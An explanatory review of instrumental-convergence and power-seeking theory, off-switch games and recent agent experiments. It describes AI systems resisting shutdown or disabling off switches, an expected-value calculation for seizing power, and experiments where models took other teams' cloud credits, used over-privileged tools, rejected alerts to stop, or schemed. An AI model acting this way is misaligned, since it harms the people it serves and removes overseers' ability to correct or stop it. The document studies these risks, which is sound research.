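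Turner and colleagues use this idea in two main theorems. One applies at every discount rate, but only if the larger set of possible futures contains a step-by-step copy of the smaller one. The junction doesn't meet this condition, because A is one step away and B is two steps away. The other covers agents that care only about average reward and compares only the places where they could end up.

In these models, shutdown is usually a single end state. When Pac-Man dies, the game stays on "game over" forever, but a living Pac-Man can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with long horizons would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say their results don't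 prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Is this the same as option value?

An agent that likes C best goes to the junction because that is the way to C, then moves to C and stays there. It would do just as well if B and D did not exist, so it would give up nothing to keep them available. Every agent in the example ends up making a permanent commitment, including the three-quarters that "keep their options open" on the first move.

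The choice of three is valuable to an agent that doesn't yet know its rewards but will learn them at the junction. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, such an agent expects 0.5 from A and 0.75 from the junction, so it would give up as much as 0.25 to have the choice. All agents of this kind go to the junction, compared with three-quarters of agents that already know their rewards. If the agent would learn nothing at the junction, it would expect 0.5 there too, and the choice would have no value.

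Option value in economics comes from the agent's ignorance of the future, as when a firm waits to see which way the price moves, whereas the three-quarters figure comes from an observer's ignorance of the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues point out that their results don't depend on uncertainty, since they also hold when we know the reward function. But the count then covers shuffled versions of that function, which the agent doesn't have. If we know the agent likes A best, we can predict that it will go to A.

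An agent that knows its goal may pass up a more powerful position. Turner and colleagues give a case in which the move toward more power is best for only a third of agents. This can happen if one move leads to a place where the agent can stay or continue to a fork with two end states, and the other leads straight to the fork. The first place has a power of 3/4 and the fork only 2/3. But two-thirds of agents want one of the end states beyond the fork, and going through the first place would only delay them.

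### Do the theorems apply to imperfect agents?

Trained AI systems rarely behave optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results beyond optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions. The agent only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it toward different outcomes. According to a post on Turner's website, turntrout, the extended results cover satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough, and policies trained by some reinforcement learning algorithms. In another post there, Turner calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for work on AI alignment and considers the 2022 paper more relevant to real training.

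The four end states show why optimality isn't necessary. Consider an agent that always goes to the end state with the lowest reward. A is the worst state in only 6 of the 24 arrangements, so this agent goes to the junction in the other 18, just as often as an optimal agent does. It goes there more often because more of the end states are on that side, even though having more choices doesn't help it get a higher reward.

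This makes the theorems more general but less useful for explaining why any one agent would value flexibility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) regards power-seeking as proven or measured in several settings, but it still describes these results as tendencies across possible goals, not facts about a particular agent.

### Do random goals favor more choices or less chance?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts from similar ignorance about an agent's desires and finds much less convergence. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly selected desires. Sia can care about how a result comes about as well as about the result. For example, it might want to calculate digits of pi and prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize more resources. In a single choice between two actions, random desires are then equally likely to favor either,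 even if one brings far more resources.

A bias toward keeping options open appears when one choice leads to others. Suppose Sia is offered five different prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game. Sia is equally likely to want any of them most, so there is an 80% chance that it will wait on the first day. As at the junction, Sia may already know which prize it is waiting for.

Gallow finds a similar bias toward keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can choose freely between two prizes if it keeps its desires, but will certainly choose the first if it changes them. Two of the three possible results require Sia to keep its desires, so in the simplest version it keeps them two-thirds of the time.

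A bias toward having more choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things equal, if Sia's desires are chosen at random, it is more likely to play, because more of its possible plans begin with playing.

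Sia also tends to choose actions that leave less to chance, which can work against the first bias. A gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, and an average is less likely to be extreme than the value of a single outcome. A guaranteed outcome is therefore more likely than a gamble to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose Sia chooses between two guaranteed outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and its desire for each outcome follows the same normal distribution. It chooses each guaranteed outcome about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%.

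Gallow suggests that this second bias could make Sia less likely to improve its own intelligence or technology, because the results are hard to predict. By the same reasoning, it could favor a specialized plan with a predictable result. But the effect is limited, because with three actions to choose from, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing any one of them, however uncertain its results.

### When does more power appeal to every agent?

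*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a limited form of convergence. In its model, an agent moves through a decision tree that ends in one of several outcomes, and the agent's power is the range of lotteries (probability distributions over those outcomes) it can bring about. The agent's goals are drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no goal in advance, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent among all the outcomes.

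Tarsney defines four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another:

| Definition | What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely to choose it, but not certain |
| Interiority | Room to improve on every lottery the other offers, in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
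| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabeling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabeling the outcomes | More likely to choose it, but not certain |

Adding D to a choice between B and C increases power by inclusion. This helps only the third of agents that like D best and makes no difference to the rest. More money can increase power by interiority. Suppose a small budget lets an agent give any one of three outcomes a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others, and a large budget lets it give one outcome 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the three outcomes prefers the large budget.

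The junction is more powerful than A only by permuted inclusion, since A isn't available there and we have to relabel it as B, C or D. Permuted inclusion guarantees less than ordinary inclusion because the extra lotteries at the junction may appeal only to agents that would have gone there anyway.

Gallow objects that if "power" means a costless ability to achieve one's ends, it is useful by definition, and proving that it is useful teaches us nothing. Tarsney replies that the results also have implications for costs. An agent that would gain from a more powerful position should accept at least a small risk to reach it.

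Tarsney's framework also covers an agent's ignorance of the future. Free information may give the agent new lotteries to choose from, and it never removes any, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Option value is therefore one source of power in this sense, but an agent can also gain power without expecting to learn anything.

### Why can't we rank most choices by power?

Inclusion and interiority are hard to satisfy, and Tarsney notes that most real choices close some possibilities that the alternatives leave open. Tarsney also proves that, without further information about agents' goals, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions so that random agents always tend toward the higher-ranked one.

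The proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three then have a 1/3 chance each. In the other position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and the other three then have a 1/6 chance each. The table gives the expected utility for two types of agent.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
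|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. Which position random agents tend to prefer depends on how common each type is, and we can't infer that just from not knowing their goals.

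Near-absolute power is an exception. If an agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, no other position could be better for it, whatever its goal. Being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is nearly as good. But an agent may still decline to seek such power if it has a lot to lose. Suppose success would give it a utility of 1 and failure 0. An agent that could expect 0.95 without trying should try only if its chance of success is above 95%, while for one that could expect only 0.1, a chance above 10% would be enough.

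Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

### Would agents seek power to a catastrophic degree?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power would help agents achieve many goals. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue it. The third, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

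Turner and colleagues' theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. Thorstad argues that such behavior falls well short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since an agent could seek power in this sense to help humanity or save the whales.

Thorstad challenges the counting itself with an example. Designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the world outside has three end states, the method used for the junction implies that three-quarters of agents with random rewards will enter Dreamland.

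If that prediction is right, designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then we can't predict what agents will do by counting states, and we also can't infer that they will avoid shutdown just because the model represents it as a single state.

The best reply is to check whether one choice's options include the other's, instead of counting them. If an active agent could still enter Dreamland later, or get the same result by doing nothing, then staying active offers everything that Dreamland does and more. Dividing Dreamland into more states doesn't change this. Tarsney uses a similar argument to show that survival usually increases power. But the reply fails if Dreamland is available only once or if waiting would leave the agent worse off. And even if the reply works, an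 agent that wants to be in Dreamland still has no reason to stay out.

Thorstad's other main objection is that we learn little about a particular agent by shuffling its goals. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her would have the opposite preference if we swapped the values they place on the two acts, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have become a robber. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad makes the related complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about how designers choose an AI's rewards.

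One reply is to consider only the goals that training might produce. *The Veto Variable* describes 2023 work by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who argue that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of the objection because it no longer counts every possible goal equally, but it still requires an assumption about which compatible goals training tends to produce.

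A second reply is that a prediction can matter without being certain. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Also, when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's gain in power is likely to be partly another's loss, so an agent that seeks power may have reason to weaken others.

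These replies support some concern about power-seeking, but they don't fill the gap that Thorstad identifies. To argue from the theorems to a catastrophe, we would also need evidence about what goals AI systems acquire, how strongly they weigh harm to people, and how much power they could realistically gain.

### What do the theorems imply about specialized investments?

A specialized investment makes some outcomes easier to achieve and others harder, so it is just the sort of choice that inclusion and interiority can't rank. Suppose an agent has enough metal to make one kind of product. It can keep general-purpose tools or build a machine for a particular product:

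| Equipment | Paperclips | Staples | Nails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose tools | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Paperclip machine | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Staple machine | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Nail machine | 20 | 20 | 100 |

Under permuted inclusion, all four rows are equally powerful because each offers three outcomes. But this treats a pile of 100 paperclips and a pile of 20 as unrelated outcomes, although an agent that wants paperclips will nearly always prefer 100. To compare the rows more usefully, we have to assume something about goals.

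Suppose each agent wants as many as possible of one of three products, and equal numbers of agents want each. If the only alternative to the general-purpose tools is the paperclip machine, two-thirds of agents stay flexible by keeping the tools. But if all three machines are available, every agent builds the one that suits its goal. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can then be sure that it will specialize, but can't predict which machine it will build.

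An agent that didn't yet know which product it would need could do better by keeping the tools. The tools would give it 60 of whichever product it turned out to need, while any of the machines would average about 47. This advantage comes from the agent's own uncertainty, so it disappears once the agent knows what to make.

The case for convergence is stronger earlier, when agents are acquiring metal. More metal means more paperclips, staples or nails, so agents with any of these goals have reason to want it if it is easy enough to get. But each agent would then put the metal through its own specialized machine.

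## When would an AI pursuing a goal commit its resources instead of keeping them flexible?

An agent that is certain it wants paperclips should build a paperclip machine, while one that has no idea what it will need should keep general-purpose tools. Many agents are in between, and a simple model can illustrate how certain they should be before they commit. The model's numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

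Suppose one of two tasks will serve an AI's goal, but the AI doesn't know which. General-purpose resources yield 1 per period on either task. Specialized resources yield 3 per period if they match the right task and 0.2 if they don't, and the AI can't convert them back. The more likely task has probability p ≥ 0.5. After one period, the AI learns which task is right without using any resources.

If the AI specializes at once, it can expect T(0.2 + 2.8p) over T periods. If it waits, it gets 1 in the first period and 3 in each later one, or 3T − 2 in total. Specializing at once is therefore better when

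p > 1 − 0.714/T

| Horizon (periods) | How sure the AI must be to specialize at once |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any p of at least 50% is enough |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

The AI loses at most 2 by waiting, and only once. If it commits to the wrong machine, it loses 2.8 in every later period, so an AI with a longer horizon needs to be more certain before it commits.

### How do the assumptions change the answer?

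Rivals can make waiting dangerous. If waiting carries a 20% chance of losing everything after the first period, the ten-period threshold falls from 93% to about 74%. If the chance of loss exceeds 44%, the AI should specialize at once even when the two tasks are equally likely. These results depend on early commitment protecting the AI, as it can protect the first firm to enter a market. If rivals could take specialized machines just as easily, the threshold would fall only to 91%.

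If the AI will never learn which task is right, it gains nothing by waiting. If two tasks are equally likely, a specialized machine averages 1.6 a period, so the AI should build one immediately. With four equally likely tasks, however, a machine for one of them would average only 0.9, so the AI should keep its general-purpose resources permanently.

A long horizon discourages early commitment in the basic model, but it also gives the AI more time to recover a fixed cost. Suppose specializing costs 6 and the AI is 90% sure of the task:

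| Horizon (periods) | Best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Never specialize |
| 4 to 7 | Specialize at once |
| 8 or more | Wait one period, then specialize |

The trade-off weakens if the AI can easily reverse its choice. Without the fixed cost, an AI that could switch machines for less than 1.2 should specialize at once, even at 50-50 odds, as long as it has at least two periods. Specializing software may often be easy to reverse, because a developer can retrain a copy of a general model and keep the original.

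An AI may also have to commit some resources to get information, as the firm with the pilot plant did. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI and includes a limited trial as an option alongside waiting and full deployment. In the two-task example, suppose the AI can learn which task is right only by putting a tenth of its resources into a specialized machine. With ten periods and a 60% chance of choosing correctly, committing everything yields 18.8 on average. The trial yields 27.1, close to the 28 the AI would get if it could learn which task is right without committing any resources.

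### Would an AI gather general resources first?

The model leaves out growth, which is the main reason to expect an AI to accumulate resources before it specializes. Suppose an AI knows exactly what it wants to make and has ten periods and one unit of general-purpose resources. In each period it can either increase its resources by 50% or convert them all, permanently, into machines that yield 3 a period per unit of resources. Converting immediately yields 30. Growing for seven periods and then converting yields about 154.

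If resources grow at a rate of g per period, the AI should keep growing them as long as more than 1 + 1/g periods remain, then commit them to its goal. At 50% growth, it should commit them with three periods left. At 10% growth, the threshold is 11 periods, so an AI with only ten periods left should commit immediately. An AI can therefore have a strong reason to accumulate resources even if it is certain of its goal and has nothing left to learn.

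Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI without serious rivals to need very few of its resources to expand. For example, it would only have to build the first of its self-copying space probes. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant resources to calculate better plans and build stronger defenses. An AI that gives less weight to later gains might still expand, because it would also give less weight to the resources it must use later to obtain them.

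An AI can accumulate resources without staying flexible. Mining equipment, for example, has very few uses, even though the metal it helps produce has many. If one probe is enough to start expanding elsewhere, the AI could also commit nearly all its other resources at home while the probe gathers more.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that to judge whether an AI would seize power to get resources, we have to compare its best plan for doing so with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how much the AI wants the power, how satisfied it would be without it, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be.

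Suppose an AI values seizing power at 100, trying and failing at −50, and continuing its ordinary work at 40. It should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it also dislikes the deception required, and this lowers the value of trying by 15 whether or not it succeeds, the chance must be above 70%.

These obstacles shrink if an AI is so capable that it could easily take over in many different ways. Failure is then unlikely, and the AI can choose a method it has little objection to. Even a slight preference for more power could be enough to motivate a takeover.

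### When would it specialize early?

An AI has the most reason to specialize early when it has a fixed goal, little time and no easy way to expand. Carlsmith's example is a coding task due in ten minutes. Extra computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to break into other computers and use them. Many commercial tasks are short enough that gathering a lot of power would be pointless.

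Companies may also want AIs to do long-term work, such as managing a retirement portfolio or helping a business grow over five years. Even a short task doesn't guarantee a short horizon. Carlsmith adds that training could give an AI a longer horizon than anyone intended, for example if its idea of being harmless included preventing harm in the distant future.

Strong rivals can give an AI a reason to commit its resources or to keep them flexible, depending on what they are competing for. If the first to build a particular product will win the market, an AI has a reason to specialize before its rivals do. If the competition is for land or energy, it has a reason to take those first, unless its rivals are strong enough to make expansion a poor investment.

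These arguments are compatible. An AI has reason to accumulate resources first if it can easily gain more and has a long time horizon, and to start on its task right away if it has a deadline and a fixed budget. Neither argument implies that an AI would hold general-purpose resources forever, unless it remained too unsure how to use them.

### What if an AI is unsure of its objective?

An AI can be unsure of the goal as well as the task. For example, its designers might want it to do whatever benefits a particular person but be unable to specify what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot in this position. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either let it act or switch the robot off.

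Let U be the action's value to the person, with switching off worth 0. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

more than the better of acting at once and switching off, where E is the average over what the robot thinks possible. This difference is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information, so this is a form of option value.

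Stuart Russell, one of the game's creators, gives the example of a robot assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The robot thinks the booking's value to its owner could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18 on average, because the owner has a 60% chance of approving, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average.

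The next table adds a more confident robot and one that is certain. It also shows how often the robot could get the wrong answer, because the owner was mistaken or the robot misheard, before booking immediately became better than asking.

| What the robot thinks the booking is worth | Book at once | Ask first, with no errors | Highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
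| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

A confident robot has little reason to ask a human before acting, and even rare human errors can remove that reason. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

Designers can't solve the problem just by making an AI extremely uncertain, because it would then ask about everything and get little done. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance between an AI too certain to defer and one too uncertain to be useful.

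### Does uncertainty guarantee that it will defer?

The argument can fail in several ways. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI might not value information. An AI may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome or doubts that it will interpret the evidence correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error in how the AI represents human values can also remove its reason to obey a shutdown command.

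An AI may also know something that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant with a program for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

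| | Program for version 1 | Program for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only on version 2, and the average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs version 1 programs without asking and asks only about version 2 programs, the average rises to 1.75. So even though the assistant wants exactly what the user wants, the best plan sometimes gives the user no chance to stop it.

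Asking the user would be enough if the assistant could tell them everything it knew. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes means the AI defers less under the best plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn what the person wants in some other way, it might disable its off switch so that it could gather the information and then decide for itself. This would keep the robot's options open but remove the person's option to switch it off.

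So it matters whose options an AI preserves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that an AI unsure of someone's preferences should protect that person's future choices. An assistant managing a person's savings could do this by keeping the money in an account the person controls. If it moved the money to an account only the assistant controlled, the money would be just as flexible, but the person would lose control of it.

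### Do current AI agents hoard resources?

The evidence is limited, but recent experiments show little spontaneous hoarding of resources. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven AI models maintain a simulated Linux computer and recorded whether they took more resources or control than their tasks required. Across 2,800 tasks, the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0% to 5.6% per model after correction for the AI judge's errors. The judge's uncorrected scores for acquiring unnecessary resources averaged 0.87%.

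Threatening to terminate the models for poor performance didn't raise the overall rate. Claude Opus 4.6 often responded by going back to repair tasks it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it started later tasks before anyone had assigned them, which Azarm and colleagues consider closer to confusion than strategy. They also warn that ten short tasks may not give power-seeking enough time to emerge.

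Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models on tasks where a shortcut could help, such as taking another team's cloud credits without permission. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The rate rose from 1.9% to 17.6% when the approved method couldn't work. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models used it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and 0.5% if it didn't.

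So the models responded to whether a shortcut was useful, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. But they were usually trying to finish a known task, and had mostly tried the approved method first. An AI that took credits to cover today's shortfall wasn't necessarily saving them for an unknown future use.

Agents show a stronger preference for broad access. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a choice of six tools for each task, three of which had more access than the task needed. Six models used one of those three in more than 30% of cases. GPT-5.2 did so on its first attempt in only 5 of 544 cases, but in 13 more after one narrower tool had failed and in another 35 after two had failed. The failures were temporary errors unrelated to access.

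An agent that chooses a broader tool may have simpler reasons than a preference for flexibility. After a narrow tool fails, it may expect a broader one to be more reliable. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models sometimes choose a powerful tool because it requires filling in fewer details.

Other experiments suggest that agents manage reserves poorly. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), AI agents ran a simulated company's finances, and the company survived to the end in only 16% of trials. Human experts raised more than twice as much capital as the agents did. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes groups of agents that undermined their own goals by taking too much from a shared energy supply. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports the opposite mistake.

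Some behavior is closer to learning first and committing later. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents exploring an unfamiliar environment generally gathered information early and then acted on it. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that an option contract didn't solve the hold-up problem if the agents could renegotiate the contract. It also found that the agents behaved more as economic theory predicts than people do.

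None of these experiments measures how much output an agent would give up to keep resources available for an unknown future task. A direct test could vary the horizon and the agent's certainty in the two-task model and check whether the agent's choices change as predicted. The power-seeking tests also used older, less capable models, and more capable agents working for weeks might behave differently.

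### Is a committed AI safer?

Putting everything into paperclip machines doesn't necessarily make an AI less dangerous, even if it leaves the AI without the means to do anything else, because the AI still needs to keep the machines running. *The Veto Variable* argues that an unfinished goal is enough to make an agent resist shutdown or redirection if either would prevent it from achieving that goal, even if the agent doesn't want power.

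In the two-task model, an AI with ten periods left and the right machine would lose 30 if someone shut it down, while one still waiting to learn the task would lose 28. Committing therefore does not reduce the AI's reason to resist shutdown. Specialized machines could also use up metal and energy that people need, just as general-purpose ones could.

A modest goal may not stop an AI from acquiring resources either. Bostrom imagines an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check that it had made 32 and that each met the specifications. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the AI would have no reason to stop if it could get more resources without giving up anything it valued.

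Certainty makes early commitment attractive to an AI, but it also weakens the AI's reason to accept correction. In the hotel example, the robot that was certain of the booking's value gained nothing by asking. If that robot is wrong about what its owner wants, it will be harder to stop.

Some experiments suggest that persistence can already interfere with human control. In *SysAdmin*, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of security alerts telling it to abandon its work, even though they contained the correct code. It suspected the alerts were fake, so the rejections don't show that it was protecting its goal. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test of older models, found scheming in about 22% to 32% of cases without an explicit goal. Adding an explicit long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81%.

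Designers want an AI that works hard at its task without trying to influence whether people shut it down. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents satisfying some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they have to give something up to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that simply maximizes one reward over time can't meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction across a broad class of environments. These results show that giving an AI a fixed task isn't enough to make it easy to stop, though they don't rule out other designs.
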